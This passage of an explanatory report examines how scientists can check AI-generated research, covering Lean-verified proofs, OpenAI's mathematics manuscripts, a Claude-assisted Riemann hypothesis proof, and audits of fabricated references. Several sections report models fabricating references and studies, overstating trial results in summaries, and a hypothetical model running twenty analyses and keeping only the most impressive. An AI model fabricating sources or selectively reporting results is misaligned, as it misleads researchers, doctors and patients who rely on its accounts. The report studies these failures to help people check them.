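| All statements | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The 95% is accurate for the whole collection, but it would badly mislead the co-author about the "30%" figure, which comes from a single trial. Even the 59% may not apply to her trial if it is obscure and the sample contained mostly famous ones.

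Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that a chatbot's overall rate of true statements would mean little, because the rate depends on the product, the topic and the wording of the prompt. It can also change between two conversations if the developer alters the model in between. If a chatbot stops giving an answer that people ridiculed, it may have improved in general, or the developer may have fixed only that answer.

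Magnus then asks whether readers could judge a chatbot's claims in the ways they judge other sources. People often test a source on something they already know and, if it gets that right, believe it on the next question too. This works with human experts because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ended exactly where the reader's does. Magnus tried this test with ChatGPT 3.5 on a topic from his own field. The chatbot gave fairly good answers about inductive risk, the subject of a well-known argument about values in science, but often terrible ones about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a closely related idea that only a handful of papers mention by that name.

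Other familiar signs of reliability also fail. People who write like physicists usually know some physics, but a language model learns the style of expert writing whether or not the content is true. An implausible answer is a good reason for doubt, as when ChatGPT said that the thesis was named after James, Popper and Lewis. A plausible answer is weaker evidence than it would be from a person, who would normally indicate whether she was guessing. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots does little to help. He does not explain this in detail, but one likely reason is that their training texts overlap, so they can repeat the same mistake.

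Magnus also claims that a chatbot can never be an authority, because it models only discourse and has no concern for truth. This part of his argument is now less convincing than the rest. The Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that models can combine facts instead of only imitating phrases. Many assistants now also search for sources, which ChatGPT 3.5 could not do in his examples.

Newer evidence supports his point about uneven reliability, which does not depend on that claim. In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, GPT-5.4's citations supported far fewer of its claims when the model could make many more searches. A user could therefore have learned little about the model's reliability in long searches from its record in short ones.

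Computational reliabilism can still work for a language model if scientists narrow the task. For example, they could fix the model version and the prompt, and use the model only to extract relapse counts from trial abstracts. They would then compare its output with counts that people had extracted from a random sample. If the true error rate were 3%, a sample of 100 abstracts would contain no errors only about 5% of the time, so a perfect score would be good evidence that the rate is lower. This evidence would apply to similar abstracts and that version of the model, but it would not show that the same model can reliably write the discussion section.

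### Are human experts any less opaque?

Researchers can trust a statistician co-author's work without being able to inspect the statistician's brain. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that relying on certain opaque AI systems may resemble a layperson's reliance on an expert, and that the division of labour between layperson and expert could be a model for using such systems ethically. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, makes a related comparison in a report by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, where he points to crystallographers, who may find the conditions that make a protein crystallise without fully understanding why they worked.

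The comparison shows that opacity alone is no reason to reject a result. But crystallographers can see whether they have a crystal, while a layperson often cannot tell whether an expert is right. She has to use other evidence, and that evidence is different for people and language models.

Experts make mistakes, and some invent data. On a narrow task, a model could well make fewer errors than a tired researcher. But a statistician who has analysed several trials correctly will probably analyse a similar one correctly, because it takes the same skills. With a chatbot, it is harder to know in advance which tasks are similar enough for past success to be a guide.

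The statistician could also lose his job and reputation if he made up the 42 relapses, and knowing this gives him a reason to be careful. Such penalties do not prevent all fraud. A company may suffer if its chatbot becomes known for mistakes, but probably not for one wrong percentage in one review. Journals generally expect the authors who publish that percentage to answer for it.

Shared norms matter most where there is more than one correct way to report a result. In the invented trial, relapse fell from 30% of patients to 21%. That is a relative reduction of 30% or an absolute reduction of 9 percentage points, and the larger figure makes the drug sound more impressive. A statistician choosing between them knows what readers in the field expect and can defend the choice. When a model writes "30%", the choice may reflect what was common in the training text or what raters liked. Choosing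 a figure is the kind of value judgement Wilholt had in mind, and it's possible that nobody on the team made it.

People can also answer questions about their work, though not always accurately. Peters is right that researchers sometimes give reasons that did not guide them. He acknowledges that people, unlike chatbots, can bring their later behaviour into line with the explanations they give. If the statistician says that he counts dropouts as relapses, his colleagues can expect him to do so in the next analysis and can object if he doesn't. A chatbot's explanation does not change its weights and may not be in the context of a new conversation. Peters replies that developers can correct the model instead, but the co-author cannot ask them to do that for her review.

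The statistician's best answer may be to open the data file, run his script again and show her the 42 relapses, rather than explain. If a model wrote the script and the team saved it with the data, she can rerun it herself without asking the model anything.

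## When can checking a result replace explaining it?

When the co-author reruns a saved script and gets 42 relapses again, she has checked the count without learning why the model wrote the script that way. Many other outputs can't be checked so simply. The table ranks five kinds of research output from easiest to hardest to check without knowing how they were produced.

| Output | What a check can establish | What people still have to judge |
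|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step follows from the assumptions | Whether the formal statement says what they meant |
| Code with tests | The code works on the inputs tested | Whether it works on other inputs |
| Repeatable data analysis | The numbers follow from the data and the script | Whether the data and the method are sound |
| Literature review | Each claim matches its source | Whether the review leaves out anything important |
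| Interpretation | It is consistent with the known facts | Whether another reading fits them better |

The first row applies only to proofs in a language that a computer can check. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose belongs much lower in the table, because only an expert who follows the argument can find any gaps.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write both a statement and its proof. A small part of the software, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from Lean's axioms (its basic assumptions) and earlier steps. The kernel applies the same check whether a professor or a language model wrote the step. According to the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, a model may even propose thousands of flawed arguments along the way, because mathematicians accept only arguments that pass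 the check.

Lean has had bugs, like any software, so programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another.

Lean's kernel does not check whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind. Suppose the co-author wants to prove that a fall from 60 relapses to 42 is a reduction of 30%. If she enters the counts as natural numbers, Lean rounds every division down to a whole number and will accept a proof that (60 − 42)/60 = 0. The proof is valid, but she meant division without rounding, so she has to enter the counts as rational numbers to get 0.3.

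People also have to check the assumptions. Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, which reveals any unfinished steps, but the list does not include conditions written into the theorem itself. A theorem about "every trial in which 201 of 200 patients relapsed" could have any conclusion and still pass, because no such trial exists. Lean also cannot establish that 42 real patients relapsed, so the co-author would have to supply that number as an assumption.

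A successful check doesn't require anyone to understand the proof. The mathematician Peter Scholze once had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs and asked for help with it. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections, and simplified it, without fully understanding it. Scholze had devised the argument and could explain its ideas to others, but when a model devises a proof, there may be nobody who can explain it.

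### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by a model it had not released. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. In late November, OpenAI had provided Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

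OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other papers used. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Lean's kernel would not have accepted an argument that depended on the wrong sign. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

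For the rest, readers depend on experts. OpenAI acknowledged this about an earlier set of proofs, writing in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". But experts have limited time, and some of the papers are hard to read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately.

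Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about results without a Lean proof. He wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

The failures matter because the model tried so many problems, about 4,000 according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If 3,600 attempts failed and whatever screening comes before publication mistook 1% of them for successes, the collection would contain 36 wrong proofs. With Lean, the number of attempts hardly matters, because a failed proof does not pass. OpenAI had taken this safer approach in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which included a Lean certificate for every argument.

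### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, have real part ½. The zeros govern how prime numbers are distributed. In large parts of number theory, mathematicians assume that the hypothesis, or a more general version, is true.

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Alpöge did not publish a version for human readers. He had a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages but considered it unreadable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the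 parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

One day later, the developers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared the proof correct. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles without errors, it proves that exact statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof.

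The formal statement was already in Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported on it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year earlier, so nobody could have worded it to suit this proof. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it. Dozens of people compiled the code. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not affect. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

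Sutherland published a log of his own checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), he found that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. One checker accepted the whole proof in a little over three minutes, and another in about 28. A person reading a line every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would need about 23 years to read it.

These checks deserve more weight than some of the press coverage. The Lean and Mathlib communities had reported checking on 21 November whether the formal statement matched the real problem, but Hindustan Times wrote several days later that nobody outside the team had yet reported doing so. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* states that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. That is nearly right, but a mistake in Mathlib's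 definition would also make it wrong, though specialists in Lean and in number theory had examined the definition carefully.

The confirmed result is narrower than some descriptions of it. Alpöge also claims a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The checks support this claim for one important family, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not for all the functions to which mathematicians extend the conjecture. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance, so the listing is weak evidence about whether the proof is valid.

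The blogger thezvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A large cut is plausible, since Alpöge wrote that his code "is full of garbage" and expected most of the argument to be unnecessary. The declaration of 21 November covers only the original proof, so the shorter one must be checked separately against the same statement. Our reader could read 76,000 lines in a little over five weeks, but could do so without understanding the argument.

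### A true theorem that nobody can explain

Few mathematicians doubted the Riemann hypothesis, so they learned little from the news that it is true. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard of Oxford told the New York Times. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, hopes that a proof will complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. In International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, he adds that people must also understand the proof for this to happen.

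Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have published his proof before he understood it. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous". Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended him, arguing that Alpöge had found the right book in a library of all possible books and had not claimed to have written it in the traditional sense. Both positions accept that a mathematician can now have a proof without understanding it.

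A rival proof has the opposite strengths. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, worked on it for almost twelve years without AI, and his draft is now about 900 pages long. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, finds it credible and without major gaps, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Masullo says it is not yet ready to submit. Experts can read his argument and may learn from it, but they have much weaker grounds for certainty than they have from Lean's check of Alpöge's proof.

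Certainty about a theorem can also settle a claim whose own proof is in doubt. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts reportedly argues that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. This follows immediately from the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians can now accept it even if they never find out whether the manuscript's argument works.

### Code and data

Scientists usually test their analysis scripts rather than prove them correct, and tests cover only the inputs someone thought of. Suppose a model writes a script to calculate how much Drug X reduces the relapse rate. The script subtracts the number of relapses on the drug from the number on placebo, then divides by the number on placebo. It passes every test in which both groups have 200 patients. For example, it correctly gives 30% for 60 relapses on placebo and 42 on the drug. In the next trial, 60 of 200 patients relapse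 on placebo and 42 of 280 on the drug. The relapse rate is 30% on placebo and 15% on the drug, a reduction of 50%, but the script still gives 30%.

Programmers can sometimes close this gap with a proof. In *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a compression library, into Lean. The translated code passed its tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. But such a proof requires a formal description of what the code should do. For compression, one natural requirement is that unpacking a compressed file returns the original. For the relapse script, the description would have to include the group sizes, and a scientist who forgot them in the tests could forget them in the description too.

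Rerunning a correct script on the published data confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether the method was good. Suppose that, of the 200 patients in each group, 10 on Drug X and 4 on placebo left the trial early, and the script counts them as not having relapsed. Counting them as relapses instead would bring the relapse totals to 52 and 64 and shrink the reduction from 30% to about 19%. Each version would give the same result each time it was run, so rerunning the script can't show which way of counting is better.

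When a result comes from data, it also matters how the analysis was chosen. A model might try twenty analyses and save only the script with the most impressive result. If the drug being tested has no effect and each analysis has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Rerunning the saved script would still reproduce its result. A scientist can ignore the failed attempts behind a formal proof, but to judge this result she needs a record of the other analyses, or new data on which to repeat the chosen one.

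### Forty claims

A literature review can't be checked by rerunning a script, so someone has to compare each claim with its source, and a busy co-author may prefer to check only some of them. Suppose a draft contains 40 claims, and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. If the co-author picks ten claims at random and recognises every error among them, her chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

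| Claims checked | Chance of finding an error | Chance of an error in the unchecked claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 55% |
| 10 | 18% | 45% |
| 20 | 33% | 33% |
| 35 | 51% | 10% |
| 40 | 55% | 0% |

She would have to check 35 of the 40 to bring the risk of a remaining error down to about 10%. She also can't learn much about the error rate from ten checks that find no errors, since that would happen about 5% of the time even if the rate were 26%.

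The real error rate is probably higher than 2%, since AI research tools often cite sources that don't support their claims. Errors also aren't independent. A model that misreads one table may get six claims wrong, much as one sign error brought down three of OpenAI's manuscripts. If the average error rate stays the same, this clustering means that more drafts have no errors, but the drafts with errors have more of them. So the co-author does better to start with the claims the conclusion depends on, and to check related claims as soon as she finds a mistake.

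Finding trials that the draft omits takes a separate search of the literature.

### Asking the model again

Generating the paragraph a second time is much quicker than opening 40 papers, and it may feel like repeating an experiment. For the four candidates in the first Drug X example, the chance that two runs give the same figure is the sum of the squared probabilities:

0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.30

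At a temperature of 0.5, the probability that the runs agree rises to about 0.39. If the program always takes the most probable token, it rises to 1. The model has no more evidence about Drug X in the last case than in the first, so agreement between runs depends partly on a software setting.

Disagreement between runs is more useful than agreement. If five runs produce three different figures for the same result, at least two of the figures are wrong, and the co-author knows which result to check. Agreement would be strong evidence only if the runs made their mistakes independently. If each run has a 10% chance of error, three independent runs would all be wrong one time in a thousand. But if every error comes from misprints in the abstracts that all three runs read, they will all be wrong 10% of the time.

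If someone repeats a query months later, a different answer doesn't prove that the old one was a fluke, because the developer may have changed the model or the search may return different pages. Authors can record the model version, prompt, settings and retrieved documents, and with an open model they can also save the random numbers. That makes the generation repeatable, including any errors.

Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's mathematical work because the company has not released the model or, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the prompts. This hardly matters for a manuscript with a Lean proof of the right statement, because anyone can run the checker on the proof without running the model.

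Checking a result with a different model is not much better than rerunning the original one. When Information Age's contributor asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's most prominent results, the reply described it as "a serious hallucination". Without an expert review or a Lean proof, a reader has no way to choose between two generated texts that contradict each other.

### When only reasons will do

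The review might conclude, "Drug X should be the first treatment for most patients." The co-author can confirm every number behind that sentence and still not know whether to agree with it. That depends on how much the side effects matter, how closely the patients in the trials resemble patients elsewhere, and whether something other than the drug could explain the results. Medicine has no software like Lean for checking the answers to such questions.

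Research involves many of these judgements. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports two case studies in which AI agents worked on open-ended research questions that people had already investigated. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish how often this happens. For the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, everyone had agreed in advance on what would count as success, and a computer could test for it. An open-ended question has no such test, so code that runs is not enough to show that the research succeeded.

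For an interpretation, the co-author does need an explanation, but it doesn't have to cover the model's activations. It must give reasons that other scientists can examine, including which trials the review considered, why it gave some of them more weight, and what result would have changed its conclusion. A model can draft these reasons, but someone who knows the field has to decide whether they are good. Under Duede's argument, the co-author can do without them if the interpretation serves only as an idea for a new experiment.

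## Do authors, reviewers and readers catch the errors in generated text?

A check can replace an explanation only if someone does the checking. Made-up references are a good test of whether people check, because anyone can search for a title to see if the paper exists. In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues reported in a letter to *The Lancet* how many made-up references had reached the biomedical literature.

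### Fabricated references in published papers

Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) describes an audit of 2,471,758 papers that appeared between January 2023 and mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, the free archive of the US National Library of Medicine. Of their 125.6 million references, 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one article in the library's index. Among these, the audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

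CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes how a program checked references. For each one, the program retrieved the article linked to the identifier and compared that article's details with the reference. Many mismatches are harmless, such as a shortened title, so a series of filters removed them. The program then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If it found the paper under another identifier, it recorded an ordinary reference error. If none of the four listed the paper, it classed the reference as fabricated. For example, "(Author, 2019)" would be classed as fabricated if its identifier led to a paper about knee surgery and no database listed a trial of Drug X with the cited title.

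Over the whole period, about one checked reference in 24,000 and one paper in 880 were affected. The rate rose steeply, however.

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

In early 2026, one paper in 277 had fabricated references, with an average of 1.6 per affected paper. Most of the 2,810 affected papers had one or two, and 246 had at least three. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked did not exist. The fabricated references fitted the narrow topic, named real urologists and had plausible dates.

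Review articles had a fabrication rate of 16.7 per 10,000, compared with 10.6 for other papers. These figures probably count affected papers rather than references, since the audit as a whole found 11.4 affected papers per 10,000. Reviews also have longer reference lists, and so more chances to include a fabricated reference. The difference therefore doesn't establish that any single reference in a review is more likely to be fabricated. It still matters for medicine, because people who write clinical guidelines rely on reviews.

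### How accurate is the count?

The system's precision was 91%, so about nine in ten references it flagged as fabricated really were. If that rate holds for all 4,046, about 364 are false alarms. These can't explain the increase. Spread evenly over all the papers, they would add about 1.5 per 10,000 papers in every period. Subtracting them would lower the 2023 rate from 4 to 2.5 and the 2026 rate from 56.9 to 55.4, so the relative increase would be larger.

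Topaz and colleagues did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that their system found. They also left out the 28.5 million references without a PubMed identifier. A paper that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so fabricated references may well be more common in that group than among those they checked. The audit covered only open-access papers, and the true number of fabricated references in them could be considerably higher than 4,046.

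### Were language models the cause?

The audit counted false references but did not establish who or what had produced them. Topaz and colleagues list careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, as possible causes. These causes can overlap, since a paper mill can use a chatbot. The team found signs of a paper mill in a surgical journal, where the same two authors appeared on 11 papers with 15 fabricated references on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria. Changes in which journals the archive includes could also have affected the rate.

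The timing is fairly consistent with language models as the cause. The rate was flat in 2023 and climbed from mid-2024. According to the letter, models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, and papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. But a paper written with ChatGPT's help and submitted in January 2023 could have appeared by that summer, so the publication delay explains a rise in mid-2024 only if most authors began using the models in late 2023 or later.

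There is also direct evidence that models invent references. Earlier studies cited in the letter found that models fabricated 30 to 69% of the references they generated on biomedical topics. More recently, *Accuracy Is Not Enough* tested GPT-5 on an examination for trainee orthopaedic surgeons. The model did at least as well as senior trainees, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, including some that accompanied correct answers. Language models are therefore a likely cause of much of the increase. To measure how much they contributed, researchers would need to know which authors had used a model and how.

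### How much scientific text do models help to write?

The best-known estimate of how often researchers use language models on their abstracts is based on vocabulary. In a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Dmitry Kobak and colleagues searched more than 15 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024 for words such as "delves" whose frequency suddenly exceeded what earlier trends predicted. If past trends imply that a word should appear in 1% of abstracts and it appears in 5%, something new must have put it into at least 4% of them. By combining many such words, the researchers concluded that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, and on up to 40% in some groups of papers.

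The 13.5% is a lower bound because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of the telltale words. The method gives a rate for a large collection, but it cannot identify a particular paper as model-assisted or distinguish a light polish from a complete draft. The figure is two years old and the share is probably higher now, but telltale words become less useful for measuring it as models change and authors learn to delete them. *SciZoom* (2026) similarly compares 28,192 recent papers with 16,754 older ones and lists formulaic three-word phrases that have become more common in abstracts.

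About 0.2% of papers in 2025 contained a fabricated reference that the audit could detect. If the estimate is right that at least 13.5% of papers had help from a model, then no more than about one assisted paper in 60 had a detected fake, even if models produced every one of them. Many authors presumably used a model only to improve their English, and others must have removed false references before submission.

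### Who could have noticed?

Topaz began the audit after a chatbot added a false reference to his commentary. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used the chatbot to polish the text. He knew that chatbots invent references and had checked his own, but he missed the false one. According to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, the reference then passed several layers of peer review and was caught only when an editor questioned it.

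Editors do not always notice errors either. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* includes an item about an editorial that the editors of higher education journals wrote together. At least nine of the editorial's 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors.

Peer reviewers rarely look up every reference, and they did not before chatbots existed. Systematic reviews cited in the *Lancet* letter found errors in about one in four references in medical journals. Most of those errors differed from fabricated references, which cite papers that do not exist. A determined reader can still find a real paper when the page number is wrong.

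Software could check references, but false alarms make this difficult. Suppose a journal's checker finds every fake reference and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. A sound paper with 40 references has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. If one of 277 submissions contained fake references, the checker would flag that paper and about 91 sound ones, and someone would have to look into each. Topaz told 林 that false alarms were his team's greatest technical difficulty.

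*The Lancet* screens submissions for references that its tools cannot find in databases. Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor there, said in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (林, 2026) that current tools cannot reliably identify realistic AI-generated references. The journal therefore also depends on its editors and reviewers to raise doubts.

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, and had acted on about 45, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Some publishers may not have known about the problem before the audit, and many of the papers were only months old. "Most people assume someone is checking," Topaz told ThePrint. His team wants publishers to check references automatically before peer review, screen papers they have already published, and retract or correct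 those whose conclusions depend on a fake reference.

### Summaries that claim more than the study did

A database search can show that a cited paper does not exist, but not that a sentence overstates the result of a real trial. Suppose a 2019 trial reported, "Among adults in two clinics, Drug X reduced relapse over six months." A model may summarise this as "Drug X reduces relapse", which leaves out the patients and the period and turns a past observation into a general rule.

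Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often this happens. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, mostly of abstracts from leading science and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of three things:

- described whole categories without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
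- reported the result in the present tense
- recommended an action

The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained such a conclusion. In the original abstracts, the figure was 20%.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
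| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

A trial found that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo in young people over 26 weeks, but had no effect on body mass index. A summary generated by LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. A doctor who read only that sentence would not know how long the trial had lasted, and might assume it had shown the drug to be safe.

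Human writers exaggerate too, so the study compared the models' summaries with expert summaries of medical papers from *NEJM Journal Watch*. On 100 full articles, the experts did not generalise significantly more than the articles did. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. An odds ratio can sound larger than the difference in percentages. For example, if 40% of the experts' summaries had generalised, about 76% of the models' would have at this odds ratio. The experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have generalised more.

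Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. Changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" counts as a generalisation even if a dozen other trials support the wider claim. Someone who asked for a summary of one paper would still want to know that the paper does not make that claim. Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but with only 100 texts, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced generalised conclusions for 40% of the medical abstracts, twice the original rate.

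### Do newer models still overstate?

The newest models in that study date from early 2025. Later tests disagree, partly because they measure different things.

Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarise 200 completed trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The prompts told the models to use only the trial record and to admit when data were missing. One annotator scored a sample of 51 outputs from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The outputs averaged 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims, by far the lowest of six scores, and 2.73 for handling statistics correctly. Supplying related research papers as background improved an automated measure of faithfulness by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the annotation scores come from one person and a small sample, they are better evidence of which fault is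 most common than of how common it is.

*Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (Knauer, Greß and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder task. In August 2025, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high to search the web and propose updates to a German guideline on a rare lymphoma. The official committee's revision was still confidential and came out two months later. Both models often called modest effects "practice-changing". They presented drugs approved only in the United States or Japan as the current standard of care, and predicted that new treatments would replace old ones where the committee listed both as options. The OpenAI model also invented 12 studies.

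The draft's accuracy fell from 11 of 13 correct statistical results in the first half to 5 of 13 in the second. The numbers are small, but a co-author who checks only the opening pages of a long draft could greatly overestimate the accuracy of the rest. When models in the same study extracted data from one trial at a time, the best reached 99.2% accuracy. Hirsch and colleagues had found a similar contrast between single documents and notes that combine several.

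Other results are more favourable. For *SciZoom*, two annotators checked 223 model-written statements about the contributions of machine-learning papers against the papers themselves. They found 91.7% fully supported and none unsupported. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 on summaries of a medical consensus about knee rehabilitation, and found that the models' summaries did not differ significantly from those of experts. The test covered a single consensus project, and each model summarised each part only once per condition, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

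A list of a paper's contributions is harder to exaggerate than a conclusion about patients. A consensus statement already contains recommendations, so a model that writes "patients should" when summarising one may not have added anything. Neither favourable result rules out the error that Peters and Chin-Yee found, and nobody appears to have repeated their study on the models that scientists use in late 2026.

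*Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests why the error might persist. Language models rated sweeping scientific conclusions more highly than both laypeople and scientists did. ChatGPT-5 preferred them for reporting science, while people clearly did not. A model that treats "Drug X reduces relapse" as good scientific style may leave out that the result came from two clinics over six months.

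The other possible cause is the text a model is given. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that a language model often interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it had the abstract than when it had the discussion section. The study covered one model and a small set of journals from one publisher. Still, an assistant that cannot get past a paywall may have only the abstract, and caveats often appear later in the paper.

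### What makes readers believe an answer?

If authors and reviewers miss an exaggeration, only readers can still catch it. Their confidence in a sentence would be useful if it were higher for sentences that are more likely to be true.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested this in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They showed people a model's answers to exam and trivia questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the probabilities the model had assigned to its answers.

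The researchers measured two gaps. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with an average probability of 70%, and 70 of them are correct. If readers expect 85 to be correct, they are overconfident by 15 points, and this overconfidence makes up most of what the researchers call the calibration gap. The discrimination gap concerns individual answers. If the model gives its correct answers an average probability of 80% and its wrong ones 47%, its probabilities help to tell them apart, but the confidence of readers who put both groups at about 85% does not.

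The experiments found both gaps. Readers overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations, and longer explanations raised their confidence without making the answers more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers had the models match the wording of their explanations to their internal probabilities, using phrases such as "I am not sure" for answers with lower probabilities.

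The participants were members of the public answering general questions. A specialist who knows the trials of Drug X might do better, but scientists also read outside their own speciality. The models' probabilities also have limits. In the first Drug X example, 0.40 was the probability that the next word would be "30", not the probability that 30 was medically correct. In a multiple-choice test, these two probabilities are closer because the next token is the whole answer.

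In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues studied what affects people's reliance on a model's answers. They first watched people use a model to answer factual questions and noted what influenced them, then ran a controlled experiment with 308 participants. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contained contradictions.

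Researchers have to measure reliance on right and wrong answers separately, as an invented example shows. A reader sees 100 claims, of which 80 are true.

| What the reader sees | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | False share of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60 | 10 | 14% |
| Answer and explanation | 68 | 13 | 16% |
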